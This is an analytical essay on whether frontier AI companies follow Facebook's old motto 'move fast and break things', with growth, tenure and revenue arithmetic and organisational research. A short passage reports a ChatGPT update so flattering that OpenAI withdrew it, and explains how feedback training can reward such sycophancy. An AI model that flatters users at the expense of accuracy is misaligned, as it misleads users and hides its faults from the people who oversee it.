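# How fast AI companies grow, and whether "move fast and break things" still describes them

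## The slogan and how to test whether it still applies

"Move fast and break things" was an early motto of Facebook, now Meta. It meant releasing quickly, accepting that some things would fail, and fixing them afterwards. Critics of the technology industry have since used the phrase to describe a whole way of doing business, and several now apply it to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). The younger of these companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have grown from a few hundred employees to thousands within about three years. Whether the motto fits AI companies depends a good deal on whether it is used in Facebook's original sense or the critics' broader one.

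### How Facebook took up the motto and dropped half of it

Fortune (2012) described a company where engineers stayed up all night to mock up new features and managers would scrap even the profile page for something better. Posters all over the campus read "Done is better than perfect" and "Move fast. Break things."

In February of that year, Facebook filed to go public, and Zuckerberg included the saying in his letter to investors. He argued that most companies slow down too much as they grow because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. In the text reproduced by Om.co (2012), he added that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough." The motto was therefore, from the start, partly a theory about growth, in which a lack of failures meant that a company had become too cautious.

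Later in 2012, when Facebook reached a billion users, employees found a small book of about 70 pages on their desks. Gergely, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer Newsletter, says people called it the "little red book", after Chairman Mao's. Its mantras, which also hung around the campus, included "Fail Harder", "The Foolish Wait" and "The Wright Brothers Did Not Have Pilot Licenses". The last goes further than the motto, because a licence is a check that other people impose for their own protection, and skipping one is different from tolerating bugs in one's own code.

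Software engineers tend to understand the motto in its narrower sense. *Safer, Not Later* (2023), an essay by the software engineer Glyph, grants that the motto is obviously terrible life advice and blames much of the damage on its spread beyond the engineering setting where it began.

Zuckerberg retired the motto on 30 April 2014, at Facebook's conference for outside developers, and the reason he gave concerned speed more than harm. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, he said that Facebook had tolerated bugs in order to move faster, but then found that stopping to fix them lost more time than tolerating them had saved. The replacement, "move fast with stable infra" (short for infrastructure), was meant to be a better way of moving fast. He backed it with promises to developers: Facebook would support its core interfaces unchanged for at least two years, label experimental features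 as such, and fix major bugs within 48 hours. The Next Web (2014) attributed the change to size, because the old approach had worked for a small company and Facebook was now huge. Zuckerberg also showed a little contrition, saying, according to The Washington Informer, that he and his colleagues had built a culture of hackers who consistently put the company's interests ahead of what users wanted.

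It is less clear how quickly the engineers' habits followed. Gergely dates the shift in Meta's engineering culture to the early 2020s, years after the slogan changed in 2014, and when he studied the company in 2022 he still found surprisingly little automated testing or documentation. He thinks Meta's 2026 reorganisation has since wrecked the more stable culture too. If his dating is right, the delay between slogan and practice is a good reason not to judge any company by its slogans.

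In 2019, Hemant Taneja, a venture capitalist at General Catalyst and an early investor in Snap and Stripe, published "The Era of 'Move Fast and Break Things' Is Over" in *Harvard Business Review*. *Why 'Move Fast and Break Things' Is Out* (Lashinsky, 2019) made the same claim in *Fortune* in April 2019. In a talk about his article, Stanford eCorner's *Focus on Mindset and Mechanisms* (2021), Taneja argued that most founders never intend social harm, and that they therefore have to study the second- and third-order effects of what they build.

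In *Big Tech goes back to moving fast and breaking things*, Meyer (2023) noted that Zuckerberg had brought back the "move fast" half of the motto in 2022, and saw a new era of recklessness beginning, with AI chatbots as one of the main examples.

### Why it suited a website

A website's code sits on the company's own machines, so an engineer can change a page, send the new version to a small share of visitors, and restore the old one if errors rise or clicks fall. Gergely credits Facebook with one of the most sophisticated automatic systems for rolling out such changes. TechCentral's *How hacker culture propelled Facebook to dominance* (2012) quotes Zuckerberg describing the accompanying philosophy, which he called the "Hacker Way", as "continuous improvement and iteration". Facebook could spot faults quickly and reverse them, and each one did little damage.

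A rough sum shows how these conditions work together. The expected loss from releasing early is

p × (h × t + r)

where p is the chance of a fault, h is the harm it does per day, t is the number of days until the company notices and reverses it, and r is whatever harm remains after the reversal. For a misaligned button, h is tiny, t is perhaps an hour and r is zero. The chance of a fault can then be very high and early release still pays, because the engineers learn something from each failure. If h, t or r becomes large, a high p stops being a sign of healthy ambition.

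By 2014 Facebook's platform was handling almost half a trillion requests a day, and other companies had built their apps on it, so a careless change could break thousands of products that Facebook did not own. This raised h, and Facebook responded with the two-year guarantee.

The case of r is less favorable. At the same conference, Zuckerberg ended an arrangement that let apps ask users for data their friends had shared, such as photos and friend lists. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, involved that kind of access. Facebook could end the access but could not retrieve data that had already been copied. And the effects that Taneja worried about, on politics or on teenagers, never appeared on an engineer's error graph. So even for a website, the conditions held mainly for bugs, and much less for the product's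 effects on people.

### Where the conditions can fail for an AI model

The slogan's assumption that faults show quickly may not hold for chatbots. Companies train them partly on human feedback, often a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and The Irish Times (2025) explained how this can push a model towards answers that please the user at the expense of accuracy or safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that was so flattering that the company had to withdraw it. A fault on an ordinary website lowers approval figures, but this kind of fault can raise them, so a company that relies on those figures can miss it. OpenAI did catch this one, but extreme flattery is easy to spot, and a milder form might well have passed for an improvement.

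Whether a company can undo a mistake in its model depends on how it released the model. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) explains that Meta has for years favoured "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone may download and modify. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Meta released four generations of its Llama models this way between February 2023 and April 2025. It can publish a better version whenever it likes, but it cannot patch or retrieve the copies that other people hold. A company can, however, change or withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot was comparing users to Hitler and Google's Bard made factual errors in its own public demonstration early in 2023, Meyer could fairly write that "these particular breakages can be undone".

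Then there is the cost of a single failure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in April that one company had built a model so powerful that it would not release it to the public. A company that expected each fault to be cheap would have released the model and patched it. This one evidently put the price of a first mistake too high for that, whatever it thought of its chances of repairing the damage later. (Companies can also pay in court: Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive practices, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) noted.)

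Changes to AI products are not all alike. A typo in a chatbot's menu is still a website bug. But the same company also ships changes to the model, often in the same release, and it can easily apply habits that suit the menu to the model.

### The companies, and growth-rate compression

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Five matter most here:

- OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, makes ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a non-profit.
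- Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models.
- Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory inside Google, makes Gemini. Its head, Demis Hassabis, has publicly rejected the motto.
- Meta, still under Zuckerberg, makes Llama.
- xAI, Elon Musk's company, makes Grok.

The leaders of AI companies disagree about speed. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Musk called for "pacing", meaning deliberate limits on how fast AI develops, but Zuckerberg did not join them, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026). He held that each company must see to the safety of its own technology, according to *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026).

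"Growth-rate compression" means growth so fast that organisational changes that usually take years happen within months. It is a descriptive label, not an established scholarly term. The changes are ordinary ones, such as adding a first layer of managers, replacing shared memory with written rules, or creating a security team separate from the people it checks. Most firms work with one of these changes for a while before making the next.

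A hypothetical but realistic company might grow from 300 employees to 3,000. If that takes ten years, its headcount doubles about every three years. If it takes three years, headcount doubles about every eleven months. With steady growth and no departures, half the employees will have joined within the last doubling time, which is three years in the slower case and eleven months in the faster one. If people leave, both figures are shorter. Facebook was ten years old when it adopted its "stable infra" slogan, while ChatGPT only came out in November 2022.

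A company can grow fast without moving fast in Facebook's sense. It might hire rapidly and still release its models cautiously. It might also break things that nobody chose to break, because half of the people on duty are new. The motto describes only failures that managers accepted in advance, but from outside these can look identical to failures caused by overstretch.

### The charge against the AI companies, and four questions

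In 2026 *The Atlantic* argued that the motto has returned in AI companies, citing cases of harm to chatbot users. The magazine had made an earlier version of this argument about OpenAI alone in 2024, after the company's board fired and then reinstated Altman in late 2023. That article said Silicon Valley had absorbed and celebrated the worst of Facebook's mentality.

The earlier version is hard to test, because a mentality leaves few records and a struggle over who controls a company is not a product release. Cases of harm are better evidence, but they cannot show on their own whether the motto applies, because even a careful company with hundreds of millions of users will have some terrible cases among them. Judging that also requires knowing what the company had checked, what it knew, and what it did when these conflicted with a launch date.

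Other writers have made the same criticism for different reasons. Kahn (2024), in *The ‘move fast, break sh\*t’ ethos of today’s AI startups*, directed it at startups that had trained music models on copyrighted songs without the owners' permission. Anil Dash (2026) traces the behavior to ChatGPT's success, which he says Google's leaders regarded as a grave failure of their own. He writes that the industry concluded that shipping any product is fine if it helps a company catch up with a competitor.

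Zuckerberg draws nearly the opposite conclusion about competition. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his view that market forces will push companies to make their models safe. Bard's errors in that 2023 demonstration give this view some support, because they lowered the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent. But investors could see those errors the same day, and the argument works best for faults that show that quickly. It is weakest for faults that users enjoy, and those most need a check before release.

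The slogan is too vague to be true or false of a company. Four narrower questions are not:

1. Does the company release before it has finished its own checks? The standard here is the company's, not its critics'. Most frontier companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold, and they usually publish a system card with each model to report the tests. An outsider can compare the promises with the dates. Facebook in 2012 would have said yes, and proudly.

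2. Does it accept harm to others as a cost of speed? Acceptance is a state of mind, so the best evidence is a document or sworn testimony showing that the people in charge expected a harm and went ahead. Harm that nobody foresaw does not count, although a failure to look for it might. An allegation in a lawsuit counts for less than a finding.

3. Is repair after release its main remedy? Every software company issues patches, so patching proves nothing. Some AI companies also defend "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive models to the public so that the company and society can learn from their use. What matters is how much the company does beforehand: whether it tests, restricts access or holds a model back, and then repairs what it missed.

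4. When speed and a check conflict, which wins? Only cases where the check had a price can answer this, such as a late launch or lost revenue. A test that a model passes on schedule reveals very little. The record is also lopsided, because a company has every reason to announce the launch it cancelled and none to announce the check it skipped, while leaks and lawsuits lean the other way.

If a yes to the third question were enough, almost every software company would be guilty. Critics are charging that the company foresaw harm to other people, had a check that might have prevented it, and put the launch date first, which also requires a yes to the second and fourth questions.

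## How fast the companies have grown: filings and company figures

Blaming an AI company's failures on overstretch requires knowing how fast it grew. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it went public in November 2026. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed a week later and included third-quarter results.

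The SEC does not vouch for the figures in a filing, as a notice on the cover page states. But investors can sue over a material misstatement in one, a risk that data vendors do not face when they estimate headcounts. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). For now, its figures come mostly from journalists and a former employee.

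### Headcount and doubling time

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the filing figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). A doubling time makes figures like these comparable across companies and periods. If headcount rises from N₀ to N₁ over a period T, then

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln(N₁/N₀)

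where ln is the natural logarithm. Anthropic grew 5.64-fold in 21 months, so its staff doubled every 8.4 months (21 × 0.693 / 1.73). A company growing at a healthy 20% a year would need about nine and a half years to do the same.

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, written for the technology publication The Information, has the best counts for 2023. OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there for about a year and wrote about it after leaving. Fortune (2026) took the latest figure from the *Financial Times*, which cited two unnamed people with direct knowledge.

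| Company | Date | Employees | Doubling time since previous figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | Late 2023 | 300 | About 6 months | Pasricha |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | 7 to 8 months | Filing, via EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | 8.4 months | Filing, via EconoTimes |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | | Pasricha |
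| OpenAI | Late 2023 | 770 | About 9 months | Pasricha |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | About 1,000 | About 15 months | French-Owen |
| OpenAI | May 2025 | Over 3,000 | Under 8 months | French-Owen |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 4,500 | About 17 months | Fortune |

In every period here, Anthropic grew faster than the hypothetical company that doubled every eleven months. OpenAI's growth has been more uneven. Its staff tripled in the year to May 2025, then grew by only about half in the next ten months. Over the full 37 months, its staff doubled about every ten months on average. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI plans to reach about 8,000 staff by the end of 2026, which would mean another burst of hiring.

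The table leaves out xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit for lack of dated headcounts of similar quality. Google DeepMind and Meta's unit are part of public companies that report staff for the whole group. The calculations about tenure and workload therefore cover only Anthropic and OpenAI, and they don't show whether the other three grew at the same rate.

Other estimates of staff numbers are inconsistent, which is why a filing is worth waiting for. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026), a page by a sales-software vendor, put OpenAI's staff at 2,659 in April 2026, a month after the *Financial Times* had it at about 4,500. The same page lists 5,012 employees in New York alone, more than its total for the whole company. For Anthropic, Contrary Research gives 1,097 employees "as of 2025", up 471% since 2022. That implies 192 people in 2022, but Pasricha counted 85 at the start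 of 2023.

Even honest staff counts go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI companies, warns that a count reported one day may be months old, and fills the gaps by assuming that hiring continued at its average rate over the previous six months. A company that doubles its staff every 8.4 months grows by 28% in three months, so a count that old is already too low. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) gave a figure of "more than 5,000" for late November, which was probably well short, since at its recent pace Anthropic would have had around 6,200 staff by then.

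Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic had grown from about 300 to 950 people in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed its hiring to maintain quality. Contrary Research quotes him as saying, "Talent density beats talent mass." The year-end headcount of about 940 is consistent with a pause in hiring.

The pause did not last. According to the filing, revenue per employee was $1.4 million for the twelve months to September 2025. Anthropic's revenue was $2.545 billion in the last nine of those months, and its revenue in the final quarter of 2024 was probably no more than the $376 million of the following quarter. Dividing total revenue by revenue per employee gives a workforce of roughly 1,800 to 2,100 in September 2025, about double the number nine months earlier. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's study of its own workforce, says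 that the company then tripled in a year, which is close to what these figures imply.

### How long the typical employee has been there

Growth at this speed determines how many people in the building are new. Suppose that headcount grows at a steady rate r and that people leave at a steady rate d, both per year and regardless of how long they have served. The company of s years ago had e^(−rs) times as many people as today's, and a share e^(−ds) of them have stayed. So the fraction of today's staff with more than s years of service is

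e^(−rs) × e^(−ds) = e^(−(r + d)s)

Median tenure is the value of s that makes this one half, which is ln 2 / (r + d).

Anthropic's growth rate r is about 0.99, so median tenure would be 8.4 months if nobody left. The venture capital firm SignalFire puts Anthropic's retention at 80% in *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*. If that means 80% over one year, the departure rate d is 0.22 and median tenure falls to 6.9 months. If it means 80% over two years, median tenure is 7.6 months.

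The investor Paul Kedrosky puts median tenure at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). This is slightly more than the formula allows, but real growth is never perfectly steady. A cruder limit holds even when growth is uneven. If nobody has left, the median employee joined when the company was half its present size, at 2,650 people. Anthropic was still well below that in September 2025, so median tenure a year later must be under twelve months, however the company grew in between.

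Kedrosky's estimate is therefore about right, but it is weak independent confirmation because he inferred it from the company's age and growth, which is roughly how the formula works. Only Anthropic's personnel records could show whether the estimate is correct.

OpenAI allows a better test of the formula, because French-Owen, who worked there, wrote that after a year he was in the top 30% of employees by tenure. Tripling the staff in a year makes r equal to ln 3, or 1.10. With an assumed departure rate of 10% a year, the formula gives e^(−1.2), or 30%, as the share of staff with more than a year's service.

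The match is only modest evidence, because the headcounts and the ranking come from the same man and the 10% departure rate is a guess. The result would be 33% with no departures and 27% with 20%, so his report is consistent with both a company that keeps all its people and one that loses a fifth of them. It does support the basic point that growth alone will make most of a workforce new within a year.

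New employees may already have experience in the field. Amodei said that Anthropic had concentrated on hiring theoretical physicists who learn fast and senior people from leading companies. Junior people made up 27% of its technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn. Experienced recruits may know a great deal about building software or training models, but they lack knowledge of the particular company, such as which system fails under load, who can stop a launch, and why somebody wrote a rule that now looks pointless.

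### Revenue, and what "80x" meant

Revenue has grown much faster than staff. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times the $1.163 billion it took in during the first half of 2025. Most of the quarterly figures come from the filing, as reported in *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. The figure for the second quarter of 2025 comes from Fortune (2026), which drew on investor documents seen by Bloomberg, and subtraction gives the first and third quarters of that year.

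| Quarter | Revenue, $ billions | Growth on previous quarter | Multiple if repeated for a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.376 | | | Subtraction: EconoTimes, Fortune |
| Q2 2025 | 0.787 | 109% | 19 | Fortune |
| Q3 2025 | 1.382 | 76% | 9.5 | Subtraction: Sacra, EconoTimes |
| Q4 2025 | 2.040 | 48% | 4.7 | Subtraction: Sacra |
| Q1 2026 | 4.731 | 132% | 29 | Sacra |
| Q2 2026 | 11.555 | 144% | 36 | Sacra |
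| Q3 2026 | 16.956 | 47% | 4.6 | Sacra |

Amodei described Anthropic's growth in the first quarter of 2026 as "80x", an annualised rate that assumes three more quarters of growth at the same rate. The fourth root of 80 is 2.99, so Anthropic roughly tripled in size that quarter. Some headlines wrongly described the company as 80 times larger.

The company's announcements are consistent with this reading. They give run-rate revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. The forum discussion *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation* (2026) lists the figures: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February, more than $30 billion on 6 April and $47 billion in early May. Tripling from $9 billion gives $27 billion at the end of March, which fits the announcement of more than $30 billion a week later.

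Actual revenue rose less in that quarter, by a factor of 2.3, because growth was accelerating and a quarterly total averages the slow early weeks with the fast later ones. Annualising exaggerates the difference, turning 2.3 into 29 and 3 into 81. An annualised multiple is a poor way to describe a company whose growth changes this much between quarters.

A second, easily confused figure of 80 comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026), which reported that Anthropic expected its run rate to have risen about 80-fold over the two years to July 2026. That is about ninefold a year, close to the tenfold annual growth the company had been announcing for some time.

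Anthropic's growth then slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Nolan (2026) led with this fall on 2 November in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) compared the same quarter with the one a year earlier. Both are correct, but Nolan's comparison is more useful for judging how much strain the company is under now.

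Growth also slowed in dollars, with Anthropic adding $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Price cuts and discounts explain only a little of the slowdown. The company estimated that they cost it about $600 million, and adding that back would raise third-quarter growth to about 52%. Even without that adjustment, the growth rate was almost exactly the same as in late 2025, and it would more than quadruple revenue if it lasted a year. It may not last, since Sacra estimates that the run rate rose only 23%, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

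OpenAI's revenue climbed earlier but has lately grown more slowly. Sacra's *OpenAI* puts its annualised revenue at $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and $20 billion in 2025. Quarterly revenue then rose about 18%, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Sacra also gives an annualised figure of $40 billion for July. Since $6.7 billion a quarter is only about $27 billion a year, either OpenAI's sales jumped by half within weeks or the two figures measure different things. An audited filing would help establish which explanation is right.

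OpenAI's annual rate was about $50 billion by the end of November, Constantin wrote, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. That was nearly 20% below target, which suggests that OpenAI had been aiming for more than $60 billion. The rate was still two and a half times the 2025 level, but the shortfall is a problem for a company that hires staff and rents computers in expectation of $60 billion.

### More revenue for each employee

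Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 to more than $6.6 million in the year to September 2026. Dividing the later year's revenue of $35.3 billion by 5,300 employees gives $6.66 million. Revenue grew twelve- to fourteenfold, while the staff grew somewhat less than threefold.

Anthropic's revenue is a fair but imperfect proxy for its workload. Customers who pay by use supplied 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, so revenue roughly tracks the work done by the company's computers. Prices also fell, so usage grew faster than revenue. The load on machines must have grown faster than the load on people, because the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue and surely don't generate a quarter of the support requests.

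Anthropic's researchers found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents, which carry out tasks under an employee's direction, were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Employees who adopted new AI tools produced more than they had before, so headcount understates how much the company can produce.

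Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. They concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. The company was studying its use of its own product and has an interest in good news about productivity, so the less flattering finding about attention is somewhat easier to believe.

### Earlier fast growers

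Comparisons with older software companies usually start from run rates. SaaStr, an investors' blog, wrote in 2026 that Salesforce took 25 years to reach $30 billion a year and that Anthropic took five. But Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to the end of March 2026 was only about $9 billion. By September the company had passed $30 billion in actual revenue, so the comparison was premature by a few months, which is a small difference next to 25 years.

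The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky made a similar comparison in Lenny's Newsletter. Atlassian, Palantir and Snowflake each have annual recurring revenue of about $4.5 billion to $6 billion after 15 to 20 years, and he said Anthropic was adding that much every few months. If anything, this understates Anthropic's growth, because its announced run rate rose by $16 billion in the 53 days between 12 February and 6 April.

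Snowflake was famous for its growth when it went public in 2020. Its revenue rose 124% in the financial year that ended in January 2021. Anthropic grew by more than that in a single quarter, from a base many times larger.

The gap in headcount growth is much narrower. Google's annual reports show 1,628 employees at the end of 2003 and 5,680 at the end of 2005, a doubling time of about 13 months. Anthropic doubled in 8.4 months while growing through a similar range of sizes. A manager from Google in 2004 would recognise the hiring problem but find the workload less familiar, because Google's staff grew nearly as fast as its revenue. Its revenue per employee rose only from about $0.9 million to $1.1 million over those two years.

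Zoom, the video-calling company, is a closer parallel. In the financial year that covered the first months of the pandemic, its revenue more than quadrupled, from $623 million to $2.65 billion, while its staff grew by three quarters, from 2,532 to 4,422. Demand rose before the company could hire enough people to meet it. In April 2020 Zoom stopped work on new features for 90 days and moved its engineers to security and privacy.

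## What research on growing firms and hazardous industries predicts

When Zoom stopped work on new features for 90 days, it was catching up with its own growth. The economist Edith Penrose explained in 1959 why fast-growing firms need to do that. Her theory and several later ones apply to a company whose staff doubles every eight or nine months, as Anthropic's has. Separate research on accidents in dangerous industries covers what happens to safety checks when people are short of time and money.

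### Experienced staff as the bottleneck

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*, Penrose asked why profitable firms do not grow as fast as demand allows. Firms can borrow money and hire strangers, but the time of their experienced managers limits how fast they can grow. These managers know the firm and one another in a way that new recruits cannot, and they have to plan the expansion and train the recruits while keeping the existing business going. Once the recruits have learned the firm, they can train others and growth can resume, so the limit applies to a firm's speed of growth and not to its eventual size. According to *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, a firm that has grown fast in one period should therefore grow more slowly in the next.

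Some arithmetic shows when the limit starts to hurt. Suppose that a recruit needs m months to learn the job well enough to train others, that headcount doubles every D months, and that nobody leaves. Then the number of recruits for each experienced employee is

2^(m/D) − 1

| Months needed to learn the job | Recruits per experienced employee, staff growing 20% a year | Recruits per experienced employee, staff doubling every 8.4 months |
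|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 0.4 | 6.2 |

Even the faster-growing company can easily train its recruits if the work takes three months to learn. If it takes a year, recruits outnumber the people who could train them, and if it takes two years, training them all is nearly impossible. Departures make all of these ratios worse. Penrose's theory therefore predicts trouble in the jobs that are slow to learn, rather than throughout the company at once, and deciding whether a new model is safe to release is probably one of those jobs.

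Anthropic and OpenAI have both grown in the stop-start way Penrose would expect. But companies also slow their hiring to save money, so the pattern only weakly supports her theory.

### What money cannot hurry

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, named the wider problem "time compression diseconomies", meaning the extra cost or poorer result of building something quickly rather than over a longer period. In their example, a British lord tells an American visitor how to get a perfect lawn. The visitor is willing to supply the soil, seed and watering, but the lawn also needs five centuries of upkeep.

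Their more practical example is research. Let k(x) be the know-how a company gains per year when it spends at rate x. Spending at that rate for T years costs the same as spending twice as much for half as long, but the slower programme yields more whenever

k(x) × T > k(2x) × T/2

which is true if doubling the budget less than doubles the yearly gain. Dierickx and Cool compare know-how to the water in a bathtub. A company can open the tap as far as it likes today, but the level still takes time to rise. Skills specific to one firm build up in this way, and so does trust. They quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who said of anyone who has to buy trust that "you already have some doubts about what you've bought".

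A company that doubles every eight or nine months should therefore have plenty of what it can buy, such as computers and experienced engineers, and run short of things like customers' trust and staff who remember why a system works as it does. But Dierickx and Cool also point out that know-how makes more know-how easier to acquire. This means a leading AI company may learn faster than its age suggests.

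They also warn that many assets do not behave like the lawn, and there is good evidence for that. In *Time compression (dis)economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) studied 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010 and found that only 12% would have cost more if the firm had hurried. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. Much of an AI company's expansion, especially its data centres, looks more like these projects than like the lawn.

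At some speed the bargain must end, and Vermeulen and Barkema (2002), in *Pace, Rhythm, and Scope*, tried to measure where. They followed 22 Dutch listed firms from 1967 to 1992, through 741 expansions abroad, and related the number of foreign subsidiaries to each firm's return on assets. In their model, a firm that opens s subsidiaries a year gains 0.412 − 0.108s percentage points of return from each one. Working this through for ten years gives:

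| Subsidiaries opened per year | Number after ten years | Gain in return on assets from each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.36 points | 1.8 points |
| 2 | 20 | 0.20 points | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 50 | −0.13 points | −6.4 points |

The best pace in this model is about 1.9 new subsidiaries a year, twice the firms' average. A moderately fast firm gets less from each subsidiary but more in total because it has more of them. Only very fast expansion destroys value. The estimate in the last row is doubtful, because five a year is more than five standard deviations above the sample's average. However, the study may well understate the danger of expanding too fast, because all 22 firms survived the whole period and any firm that went bankrupt by expanding would be missing from the sample.

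Vermeulen and Barkema also found that firms gained less when they expanded in bursts, with idle years in between, or when they entered many countries or lines of business at once. A company that has outgrown its managers needs a pause, as Penrose argued, but firms that alternate between fast growth and pauses seem to gain less than firms that grow steadily to the same size.

### Pairs, levels and crises

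Growth also multiplies the possible relationships inside a company. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Anthropic grew from 940 people to 5,300 in 21 months, which is less than a sixfold increase, but the number of possible pairs grew 32-fold, from about 441,000 to about 14 million. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

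In a hierarchy, employees don't each have to talk to all their colleagues. If everyone except the chief executive reports to one person, a company of 5,300 people needs only 5,299 reporting lines. If each manager has eight reports, a company of 940 needs five levels and a company of 5,300 needs six, so growing from one size to the other adds only one level to the organisation chart.

But the number of managers grows from about 117 to about 660. Even if all the original managers stayed, four out of five managers would have managed there for less than 21 months. A warning from the lowest level also now passes through four managers on its way to the chief executive, and each can soften or forget it. If each passed on 90% of what mattered, about two-thirds would reach the chief executive.

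Greiner (1972) argued in *Evolution and Revolution as Organizations Grow* that companies move from informality to hierarchy through a series of crises, each caused by the solution to the one before. Founders who run everything by conversation lose control as the staff grows, so the company brings in a strong manager who introduces budgets and job descriptions. This works until lower-level employees, who know the work better than their bosses, come to resent asking permission. Senior managers then delegate, and later find that the units are pursuing their own plans. They respond with planning and reviews, which accumulate until procedure matters more than solving problems. Large companies try to reduce this red tape with teams drawn from several departments.

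According to Greiner, companies that survive a crisis usually have four to eight years of calm, though less in fast-growing industries. A company that doubled every 8.4 months would grow more than 50-fold in even four years, and no single way of managing suits both 100 people and 5,000. The crises would have to come much closer together or overlap. One department might still be waiting for a founder to decide everything while another already had too many procedures.

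Greiner's model is hard to refute because it rests on case histories and its phases can last anywhere from 3 to 15 years, according to his 1998 commentary. He also observed that easy profits let a company put off a crisis, because firms that make serious errors in a booming industry can still report good results. If he is right, twelvefold revenue growth is poor evidence that an AI company is well managed.

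### What happened to start-ups

The best statistical evidence on reorganisation comes from a Stanford project on young technology firms in Silicon Valley. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, used interviews in which founders described the model of employment they had started with and current chief executives described theirs. The answers differed on three points: what ties people to the firm, how it chooses them, and how it controls their work. Five combinations were common:

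- "Engineering" firms hired for specific skills, offered challenging work and relied on colleagues to keep each other in line.
- "Star" firms hired for potential and left people alone.
- "Commitment" firms wanted a family feeling and chose people who fitted in.
- "Bureaucracies" hired for skills and relied on formal procedures.
- "Autocracies" paid people and watched them.

The researchers had staff turnover figures from 101 firms for 1991 to 1995. Their simplest regression predicts annual turnover of about 7% at a firm that had kept its founding model and about 21% at one that had changed on all three points. (Baron and colleagues put the gap at 3.9 points. They squared the difference between two square roots, when they should have squared each prediction and then subtracted, so they made their own finding look much smaller than it is.)

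Most of the employees who left seem to have been long-serving, though the evidence for this is indirect. For each point that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was 4.6 percentage points lower, even after allowing for recent turnover. A fast-growing firm needs long-serving staff to train new hires.

Growth itself had no consistent effect on turnover. This suggests that a firm can add people quickly without driving others out, as long as it does not change the terms on which they joined. However, the researchers did not know when each firm had changed its model, so in some cases high turnover may have come first and prompted the change.

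*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) followed 154 firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. Changing the employment model roughly tripled the risk of failure, while bringing in an outside chief executive and keeping the model made no detectable difference. The estimate is imprecise because so few firms failed, with a 95% confidence interval running from a risk about 16% higher to one about nine times higher. None of the "commitment" firms failed, but there were only 11 of them, and at the sample's overall failure rate, 11 firms picked at random would all survive about one time in nine.

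In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), Hannan said that bureaucratic models work better for scaling up but that moving to one from a star or commitment model "proves to be dangerous". AI companies probably started closer to the star and commitment models. Physicists hired because they learn fast would fit the star model, and people who join for the mission would fit the commitment model. Such a company may need more procedure just when adding it is most likely to make its veterans leave.

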